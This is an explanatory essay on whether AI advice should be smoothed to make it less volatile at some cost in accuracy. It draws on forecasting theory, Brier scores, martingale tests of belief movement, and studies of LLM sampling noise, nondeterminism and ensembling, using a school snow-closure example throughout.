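# Should AI advice be made less volatile at some cost in accuracy?

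## What volatile advice is and why anyone would smooth it

Many AI systems give advice as a probability, a recommended action or both, and their advice on the same question can change from one day to the next. Volatility is how much the advice changes between one statement and the next. Designers can reduce it by smoothing, which is any step that makes successive statements differ less than the model's successive estimates do. For example, they can average today's figure with yesterday's or hold back a change until it has lasted a while. Smoothing may help the people who rely on the advice, or it may hide changes they need to see.

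A school official has to decide whether to close school on Friday because of snow. Each morning from Saturday to Thursday, the official asks an AI system how likely heavy snow is on Friday, and it answers 30%, 40%, 30%, 45%, 25% and 40%. The daily changes add up to 70 percentage points, but the last figure is only ten points above the first. The vendor could have shown the average, 35%, every day and spared the official a week of second thoughts. Whether that would have helped the official depends on why the figure moved.

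### Why the figure moves

New evidence is a good reason for advice to change. Satellites and ground stations send in new observations all week, and forecasts that ignored them would be worse. Successive forecasts have to differ if they are to improve, according to *Jumpiness*, a page of advice to forecasters from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). But some changes can be a sign of a problem with the earlier forecast. Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, imagines a Monday forecast that puts the coast of Texas at risk from a cyclone. Tuesday's forecast could reasonably narrow the risk to one stretch of that coast, but if it moves the landfall to Florida, which Monday's forecast had not flagged at all, then Monday's forecast was overconfident.

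The figure can also move when nothing has happened to the weather. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question put twice may bring back two answers. Change that reflects no new evidence is noise. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), researchers ran an AI forecasting system five times on each of 50 questions from a prediction market, and the probabilities for a question had a standard deviation of about four percentage points. They considered this highly stable, and it is, but it means that 35% could as easily have been 31% or 39%. Advice in words has the same trouble. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes two runs of one model on whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. One answer listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on the site's domain; the other insisted that encryption was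 the only one. (Most answers did agree: the models in that study were consistent on roughly 90% to 97% of prompts.)

Advice can also change because the vendor has changed the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) separates "version drift", where the provider alters how it serves a model under the same name, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name but behaved differently. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Fixing the version is only a partial defence. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) puts it, "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", since the provider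 still controls the systems around the model.

A change of model is hard to classify as noise. It brings no new evidence about Friday's snow, but the new model may interpret the existing evidence better. It may also interpret it worse on this question, even if it is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies these "negative flips", where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. In one example, an older Qwen model answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the blue whale, and its successor answered that it is the howler monkey.

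The official can't tell from the screen what caused each change. Sunday's rise might reflect new observations, Monday's fall might be noise, and Wednesday's twenty-point drop might come from a model that the vendor installed overnight. To tell a new version from noise, even a specialist needs to know how often one version gives different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

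### Confidence, recommendation and accuracy

Local officials have to turn the probability of snow into a decision about whether to close schools. They often face a yes-or-no choice, or a choice between closing, delaying and sending children home early, as a researcher explains in Weather Underground's *How Snow Days Happen*. So it helps to distinguish a system's stated confidence, which is the probability it shows the user, from its recommendation, which is the action it advises.

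The two can differ greatly in volatility. Suppose the system recommends closing whenever the chance of heavy snow is 40% or more. Its recommendations to the official over six days are then open, close, open, close, open, close, with five reversals. If the threshold were 50%, the recommendation would be "open" every day, although the confidence behind it would change just as much.

Stated confidence can also differ from the model's own estimate, and either can be inaccurate. The usual standard is calibration, which means that confidence matches frequency. For example, heavy snow should fall on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of it. Language models are not automatically calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidence that models gave to four answers of which only one could be right. The total should have been 100%, but when the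 answers were presented as the model's own, it averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. People are overconfident too. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a table of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

But advice can be calibrated and perfectly steady without being useful. If heavy snow falls on one winter Friday in ten, a system that shows 10% every winter Friday is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether snow is more likely this Friday than on any other.

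A good Brier score is harder to achieve than calibration. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. Thursday's forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if heavy snow falls and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not. Brier's own version also added the squared error on "no snow", which doubles the numbers. On that scale, ten sample forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been calibrated, because it rained exactly 30% of the time, but would have scored 0.42.

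### Why people smooth

Meteorologists have argued for decades about whether to smooth forecasts, and the case for smoothing rests mostly on how changing forecasts affect the people who use them. ECMWF tells its forecasters that customers dislike jumpy forecasts and that some of their precautions are expensive or hard to reverse. A school that announces a closure on Tuesday, withdraws it on Wednesday and announces it again on Thursday makes parents rearrange their work three times. Richardson cites a simple decision model in which the jumpier sequences of forecasts led to the greatest overall expense.

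Another worry is that people will stop listening to advice that keeps changing. ECMWF's *Forecast User Guide* says that "a good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast." If the official gives up on the system after Wednesday's sudden change to 25%, the quality of Thursday's figure hardly matters. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* reports that forecasters widely believe consistency matters to trust, and can be reluctant to revise a forecast for that reason. Experiments suggest, however, that inaccuracy reduces trust more than inconsistency does.

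In March 2017 the US National Weather Service acted on this belief. Its forecasters had predicted 18 to 24 inches of snow for New York City. The afternoon before the storm, computer models showed much less snow, but the forecasters kept their prediction because they did not want to confuse the public (Borenstein, 2017, *Weather Service decided last minute not to cut snow forecast*). Central Park had a little over 7 inches by late the next afternoon. In a fuller version of the report (Claims Journal, 2017), Greg Carbin, a senior forecaster at the service, explains that a late cut might have suggested that the storm was no longer a threat, when ice and sleet still made it dangerous.

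Not everyone accepts that this was smoothing for the public's benefit. A meteorologist on the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2017) attributed the decision to established forecasting practice and rejected the idea that the service had hidden the truth. Both motives may have played a part, since there are sound reasons not to change a forecast with every model run. But Carbin himself explained the decision by the message people would take from a change, not by a belief that the higher number was right.

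### What smoothing costs

ECMWF says that always following the latest forecast minimises error over a long period. It describes the reason for damping the jumps between forecasts as "psychology not statistics", because the forecaster gives up some accuracy in return for better reactions from customers.

For a stated probability, the accuracy lost to smoothing is the rise in the Brier score from showing the smoothed figure instead of the model's own. Suppose that on Thursday good new evidence raises the model's estimate to 80%, but the display shows 50% because it still gives weight to earlier, lower figures. If the model is calibrated, heavy snow follows such an estimate eight times in ten. Showing 80% then gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while showing 50% gives 0.25. Smoothing therefore raises the score by 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap.

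Some smoothing makes advice both steadier and more accurate, and it is hard to see why anyone would object to it. Suppose the official had got all six figures on one morning, by asking the same question six times on the same evidence. If heavy snow falls, the six have an average Brier score of 0.4275, while their mean, 35%, scores 0.4225. If it does not, the scores are 0.1275 and 0.1225. Lower scores are better, so the mean is better by 0.005 either way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a proof that the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the forecasts do on average. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging was critical to the performance of the AI forecasting system it describes.

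Averaging over six days, however, gives Saturday's stale information as much weight as Thursday's. The harm this does depends on how far off Friday is. In ECMWF's figures for air pressure over northern Europe, the forecast from 12 or 24 hours earlier beat the latest one about 40% of the time at six days ahead, but only about 15% of the time at two days. So relying on older forecasts loses fairly little accuracy at the start of the official's week and more as the decision approaches.

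### What the overseer needs to see

The Brier score measures only the accuracy of the figure. The official also has to decide how far to rely on the figure, and smoothing can affect that decision too. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, describes the calibration of trust as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust calibration is a property of the person and is separate from the calibration of probabilities. People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

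Automation bias is a more specific failure, in which people follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss something because the aid did not report it. An official makes the first mistake by closing the school on the system's recommendation even though the road crew has just reported a forecast of plain rain, and the second by never thinking about ice because the system covers only snow. Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants, as when the official stops looking at the public forecast after a month of good figures. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), practice does not cure complacency, which tends to appear when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as school officials do on a snowy morning.

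Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that a system is wrong or has changed, and to correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably do not include a snow adviser. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override the output and halt the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which statutes rarely name (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

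One argument against smoothing is that a change in the advice may be the warning an overseer needs. Hewson (2017), in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a set of ECMWF training slides, points out that a weather forecast may jump a long way because the system is getting to the correct answer sooner. A display that damps the jump delays the correction. Steadiness is also poor evidence of quality. ECMWF warns forecasters not to think a forecast more reliable because it has barely changed since the last run. Users of a smoothed display are likely to make that mistake, even though the display itself created the steadiness. They may also check steady advice less.

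The argument is even stronger when the model itself changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes counting how often a request's outcome, such as being answered or passed to a human, differs between the old version of a system and the new one. It doesn't treat a changed outcome as a failure in itself, since the update may be an improvement, but somebody should inspect the requests affected. The official has no such count. Facchini argues that neither the organisation using a provider's model nor its regulator can tell from a response that the model has changed. If the vendor did swap models on Tuesday night, the official's only sign of it was the fall from 45% to 25% on Wednesday morning, and a display that stayed at 35% would have hidden that fall.

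## How much a rational adviser's confidence should change

Probability theory gives a standard for how much an adviser's confidence should move as evidence comes in. Over many questions, this standard can show whether a system's confidence changes too much or too little for what the system is learning, but it can't show the official whether Wednesday's fall from 45% to 25% was right.

### Why the next change should be unpredictable

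Suppose that on Wednesday the system gives a 40% chance of heavy snow, and new observations overnight will move that to either 70% or 20%. The chance that it rises to 70% has to be 40%, because 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. If the chance of a rise were 60%, the expected forecast for Thursday would be 50%, and the system should already be showing 50%. In general, the expected value of a rational adviser's next probability equals its present one, which is called the martingale property.

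The property concerns the average change, so rises and falls need not be equally likely. Here a fall is more likely than a rise, but it is also smaller. The size of a change can also be predictable. The official may know that tonight's observations will change the figure a lot and still expect no change on average.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) used this idea to test professional forecasts. A forecast is efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. A weaker test uses only the forecaster's past forecasts. If they are efficient, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. For forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that a forecast that had just gone up tended to go up again.

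Smoothing produces this pattern. If the model's estimate jumps from 40% to 80% and stays there, and the displayed figure moves half the remaining distance each day, the official sees 60%, then 70%, then 75%. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the 80% from the first rise and predict the next two.

Some forecasters smoothed their forecasts on purpose. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, quote Nordhaus's remark about one who told him that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy". Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) analysed about 1,200 forecast revisions and found that forecasters took in new information slowly, in a pattern that fits a dislike of large, rapid changes. They also saw possible signs that forecasters were moving towards a consensus. So the correlation shows that the forecasts left information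 unused, but not why.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss the cost of large revisions. Van Belle and colleagues simulated two forecasters of demand for a perishable product. Both start with the same bias and halve its size at each of two revisions, but one stays on the same side of the truth while the other overshoots it every time. Their accuracy is nearly the same, although the second forecaster's revisions are three times as large. A seller who adjusts orders after every forecast earns between 0.8% and 3.5% more with the steadier forecaster, because changing an order costs money.

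That is a benefit of steadiness, but neither forecaster's predictions have the martingale property. After seeing one revision, the seller could predict that the steady forecaster's next revision would go in the same direction and the jumpy forecaster's would go the other way. A seller who noticed this could correct both forecasts.

### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to work out how much a probability should move. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. They show that a rational adviser's expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

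One of their examples uses two fair coins, tossed one after the other. The probability that both will land heads starts at 25%. It rises to 50% if the first coin lands heads and drops to zero if it lands tails.

| First coin | Second coin | Chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads | Tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
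| Tails | Heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails | Tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and ends at zero.

The proof takes only a little algebra. For a single change from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

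The adviser already knows p, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. The martingale property makes the average of p − q zero, so the average of the whole expression is also zero. Adding up the changes gives the result for any number of updates. Too much movement means that the expression is positive on average, which happens when confidence tends to drift back towards 50%, falling from above it or rising from below it.

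Once the outcome is known, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total of the squared changes depends only on the starting probability. For a question that starts at 50%, it is 0.25, whether the evidence arrives in one piece or in a hundred. Without squaring, there is no limit on the total, which was 70 percentage points for the official over the week, because a rational adviser's changes can add up to any amount if they come in enough small steps.

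The squared changes in the official's week add up to 0.105. The final step, from Thursday's 40% to the outcome, adds 0.36 if heavy snow falls and 0.16 if it doesn't, for a total of 0.465 or 0.265. A rational adviser's expected total is 0.21 for a question that starts at 30%, so the week had more movement than average either way, but that is weak evidence of a fault. The average shows only that a rational adviser would reach 0.465 on at most 45% of such questions, since a higher share would push the average above 0.21.

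For a question that starts at 50%, the same reasoning requires a total of 5 to reject rationality at the usual 5% level. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a little over 2 is enough, and their calculations suggest the true figure is about 1.3.

An adviser can also pass this test while ignoring evidence. Suppose someone reports the chance of two heads only before the first toss and after the second. The figure rises from 25% to 100% a quarter of the time and falls to zero otherwise, so the average movement is still 3/16. A snow system that updated its displayed estimate only every second day would also keep the equality, although its figure would be out of date in between. Mixing old estimates into the new one generally breaks the equality.

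Calibration does not guarantee that an adviser's confidence changes by the right amount. An adviser who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence will swing back and forth for as long as evidence keeps arriving.

### What noise and smoothing do to the total

Noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Suppose each figure the system shows is a rational probability plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each change then includes the errors in both the old figure and the new one, which adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the average movement per update. Over 20 updates, this adds 0.10 to the 0.25 expected for a question starting at 50%, so the system would seem to move 40% too much.

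That much noise is realistic. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a forecasting system, built on a small Qwen model, in which two runs on the same question differed by 0.06 on average, even though each run's forecast was already the median of five attempts. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 0.053 per run.

The effect is smaller when confidence is near 0% or 100%, where there is less room for error. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, noise of about 0.05 at 50% confidence raised the total by only 8% over 20 updates, because the simulated adviser soon became nearly certain.

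Smoothing has the opposite effect. If decisive evidence takes an adviser from 50% to 100% in one jump, the movement is 0.5² = 0.25. If the display covers the same distance in five equal steps, the movement is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty falls by 0.25 in both cases, so the smoothed display shows too little movement for that reduction.

Confidence can climb this evenly without any smoothing. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. Suppose five days remain, the risk of a gaffe is the same each day, and he has a 50% chance of getting through all five without one. As each day passes without a gaffe, a rational observer's confidence that he will win rises from 50% to 57%, 66%, 76%, 87% and finally 100%. The movement is 0.052, almost the same as on the smoothed display.

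The rest of the expected movement comes from the elections he loses, where a gaffe might send confidence from 76% to zero in a day. With more days and a smaller risk on each, the movement in the elections he wins can be as close to zero as you like. A single very steady sequence therefore can't prove smoothing. An observer needs many sequences to find out whether sudden falls ever occur.

The most cautious version of the test needs many questions. With 20 questions that start at 50%, it sets no lower limit on total movement. With 200, the expected total is 50, and a total counts as too low only if it is below about 15. Augenblick and Rabin prefer a more sensitive test, which averages the excess over all the individual changes. Even that test can miss a problem, because opposite errors can cancel out. For example, if a noisy model's confidence is smoothed before it is displayed, the displayed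 confidence might move by the right amount.

### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin tried their test on people first. Between 2011 and 2014, about 3,400 volunteers gave and updated probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Their estimates moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting error is an unlikely explanation, since it would need a standard deviation of 0.13 at a probability of 50%. The excess also looks like a personal habit, because people whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half.

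One possible reason people's confidence moves too much is that they give too little weight to what they already knew. In a simulation, even an adviser who gave earlier evidence 95% of its proper weight at each update moved 14% too much, and one who gave it 85% moved 66% too much.

The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play from how often teams won in similar situations in past games. Over more than 11,000 games, its estimates moved about 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin knew of no smoothing step in the algorithm. They suggest that the game may have changed since the seasons the algorithm draws on. If late leads are safer now, its estimates will approach certainty too slowly.

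Betting markets came closest to moving by the rational amount. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, the odds in nearly 300,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, and only 1.2% too much when the smallest trades were excluded.

But an average close to the right amount can hide overreaction at some times and underreaction at others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that prices in both sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. In an experiment, 500 people treated very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was and reacted too little to strong evidence, which suggests why prices moved this way. If an AI adviser had the same pattern, smoothing would correct its early overreaction but make its late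 underreaction worse.

### What language models do

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models with a simple regression:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error.

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero, because the starting belief should not predict the change. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low. The researchers call this pattern belief entrenchment.

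The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions from three domains. The first was forecasting, with questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the third, the models used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept it.

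When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. These effects are small for a single step of reasoning. At 0.037, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% widens by about two percentage points, and at 0.103 it widens by about six. But the effect may add up over a long chain of reasoning. When a model debated a copy of itself about the forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

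More entrenched setups tended to make worse forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, setups with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. Setups with an entrenchment score of about 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. The researchers could not show the same link for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy a measure of the right answer.

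The study measured belief by having GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rate how confident it sounded at each step, not by using probabilities that the models stated. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated 20 problems or fewer. That is good agreement, but judges can share a bias. If they all mistook length for confidence, they would find entrenchment where there was none. The study also examined only what happens as a model reasons, and He and colleagues leave the model's response to new outside evidence for later work.

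Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, looked at that response and at the effect of a judge's random errors. If the judge accidentally rates a belief too high, the starting point goes up and the next change goes down, which pushes the slope below zero. They checked this on a simulated, perfectly rational agent. With random errors added to its beliefs, the agent had a slope of −0.035 and seemed to move too much. Their correction brought both measures back to about zero. Purely random errors therefore can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may even have made them too low.

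Akke and colleagues then had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments and learn from the results. Even after the correction, the models' beliefs moved too much at every step and the slope was negative. The first batch of results changed beliefs about three times as much as later batches did.

So models seem to become entrenched in their views when they reason without new data and to overreact when they receive it, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Smoothing would reduce overreaction but make entrenchment worse, so a designer would have to measure which problem a model had before deciding whether to smooth its advice.

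The wording of a fact can also change how much it moves a model's forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows forecasts over a whole search for evidence, but Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests one sentence at a time. Jhang asked models for the probability of a statement before and after they read a sentence that made it more or less likely. In all 15 setups, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began with "Someone said that". Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be here, because the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

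In the longer searches, more evidence did improve the forecasts. One agent's Brier score on 229 questions fell from 0.200 at its first recorded belief to 0.160 at its last. The score changed little over the final quarter of the search, and higher confidence did not always mean a better forecast. The instructions for another forecasting agent, *AlphaBet* (2026), warn against changing a forecast for the sake of it ("numerical movement is not evidence of a good update") and allow the agent to leave a forecast unchanged if it can justify doing so.

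## Changes in AI advice that no new evidence explains

The snow system's answer can vary from run to run, and it can also change because the official words the question differently or happens to mention an opinion. Ways of reducing these changes differ in their effect on accuracy. Averaging several answers makes the advice more accurate, making the software give identical answers to the same question does not, and some kinds of retraining make the advice less accurate.

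### Random choices of words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A different pick early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured the effect on a common office task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked it ten times for the main complaints, then did the same with two similar questions. To compare two runs, they used a measure called theme churn:

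churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number that match. Themes with nearly the same meaning count as a match, so a mere change of label does not raise the score. Two lists of five themes with only one in common have a churn of 0.8. The average was 0.765, so a manager who set priorities from one run would have set mostly different ones from the next.

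Splitting the records among ten calls to the model and combining the results did not help (0.841). A production system that had already sorted the records into fixed categories had much lower churn (0.104), and its counts for matching themes never differed. The counts agreed because the system was looking up stored labels, so if a record was in the wrong category, every run would repeat the mistake. Bagal and colleagues point out that they measured stability, not correctness.

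A reader can't spot this kind of noise in a single answer, even a good one. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Gemini 3.1 answered a question about Linux file permissions twice. Both answers scored 9 or higher for quality, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose a model's answers to one question scatter around a central value m with variance σ². If the outcome is o (1 or 0), the expected squared error of one answer is

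(m − o)² + σ²,

and the expected squared error of the mean of n independent answers is

(m − o)² + σ²/n.

Averaging shrinks the second term, which comes from noise, so the mean is steadier and more accurate than a single answer. Averaging does not change the first term or bring m closer to the truth.

The formula also shows how much averaging can improve accuracy. In tests of *AIA Forecaster*, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten had 0.1140. Averaging ten runs should remove nine-tenths of the noise term, so the drop of 0.0042 implies a standard deviation between runs of about seven percentage points. Further runs, however many, would lower the score by only about another 0.0005. The developers found that most of the benefit came from the first five runs.

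Noisier forecasters gain more from repeated runs. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches ten times per question, which improved its score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. By the same reasoning, the standard deviation across its runs was between 10 and 11 points. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that taking the median of five forecasts changed the score from 0.1655 to 0.1610.

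However, averaging is not always the best use of the extra computing. In *CHAIN* (2026), averaging five DeepSeek-V3 forecasts brought only small improvements across eight datasets. A method that made the model work through causes and timing used about the same number of calls and had a Brier score 0.032 lower.

Averaging the answers also matters, because a single forecast chosen from among them still carries its own noise. *AIA Forecaster* reports that when a language model read ten forecasts and chose the best, the score was 0.1191, compared with 0.1199 with no combining at all.

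### Errors that every answer shares

Suppose the snow system counts sleet as snow, so its answers scatter around 35% when the evidence supports only 20%. Averaging a hundred runs would give the official a steady answer of about 35%, but it would not correct the error from counting sleet.

The forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* shared a bias of this sort, staying too close to 50%. A fixed formula that pushed the averaged forecasts towards 0% or 100% improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had brought. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score got 1.7% worse, so a developer has to measure a system's bias before correcting it.

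Averaging the answers of different models reduces error only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors average zero and have correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the mean squared error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes about 15% of the squared error, compared with more than half for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

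That comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because forecasters who all rightly give an event a 10% chance will all be wrong when it happens.

Newer models show the same pattern, though. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the probabilities improved on the typical model's Brier score by 0.0047, or about 1%. Letting the models search the web improved it by 0.023, nearly five times as much.

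Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone when that model is much better than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they tended to outvote the ones that were right. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

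Averaging also hides useful information about how far the answers disagreed. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models as agents. The models were more often wrong on tasks where their steps varied from run to run. However, on the hardest tasks this pattern reversed for three of the four models, and some agents reached the same wrong answer every time. Still, a vendor who has already paid for ten runs can show the range of answers next to the average at no extra cost.

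### Rounding errors

An operator can switch off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. The answers may still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.

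The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines, Horace He concluded that varying load is the primary reason why nearly all language-model services give varying answers (quoted in Willison 2025). The official's snow forecast may therefore depend on how many other people are using the same service that morning.

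A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the next token a small Qwen model preferred when it processed a text alone with the one it preferred when it processed the same text in a batch of 32. The two differed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were very close. But a long answer has many steps, and one changed token can alter everything after it. On school maths problems, more than half of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

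Processor setup and batch size most affect the results of models that reason at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the combinations was 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers.

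These errors do not seem to raise or lower accuracy. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran models on 902 maths questions in 6,596 wordings with the random draw switched off. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about as often for the better as for the worse.

Engineers can remove the variation without changing the model. They can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this option for SGLang, a program for running language models. Engineers can also calculate with 32-bit numbers. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, either method can roughly double the computation required. Yuan, Li and colleagues reduce the memory needed for the 32-bit method by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

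To avoid that overhead on every request, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained small models to widen the gap between their top two tokens. The share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, with larger drops when they trained for a wider gap.

Reproducible software makes a noisy answer repeatable but doesn't remove the noise. If a model's answers scatter between 28% and 42%, the official might get 41% every time on Monday morning, and the expected Brier score would still include all of σ². On Tuesday the system reads new observations, and when its input changes, the noise can change too. Reproducibility helps an auditor repeat Monday's calculation, but it may do little for an official who watches the figure from day to day.

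### The same question in different words

The chance of heavy snow and the chance of no heavy snow should add up to 100%. When a model answers the two questions separately, the answers do not always add up to 100%, because each wording can lead it to different evidence or reasoning. In tests by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, the squared difference between the total and 1 averaged 0.047, equivalent to a total of about 122% or 78%.

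Some of that inconsistency is random variation between runs. Averaging ten runs of each question reduced violations of this rule, and of its extension to several outcomes, by 42%. Averaging ten runs should remove about 90% of the random part, so a little under half of the inconsistency was random. The rest was a repeatable response to the wording, which averaging more runs would not have removed.

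They then compared ways of making the answers agree:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | 6.6% better | 42% fewer |
| Adjust the probabilities by formula until they agree | 2.8% better | None left |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | 4.0% worse | None left |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | 9.3% better | 86% fewer |

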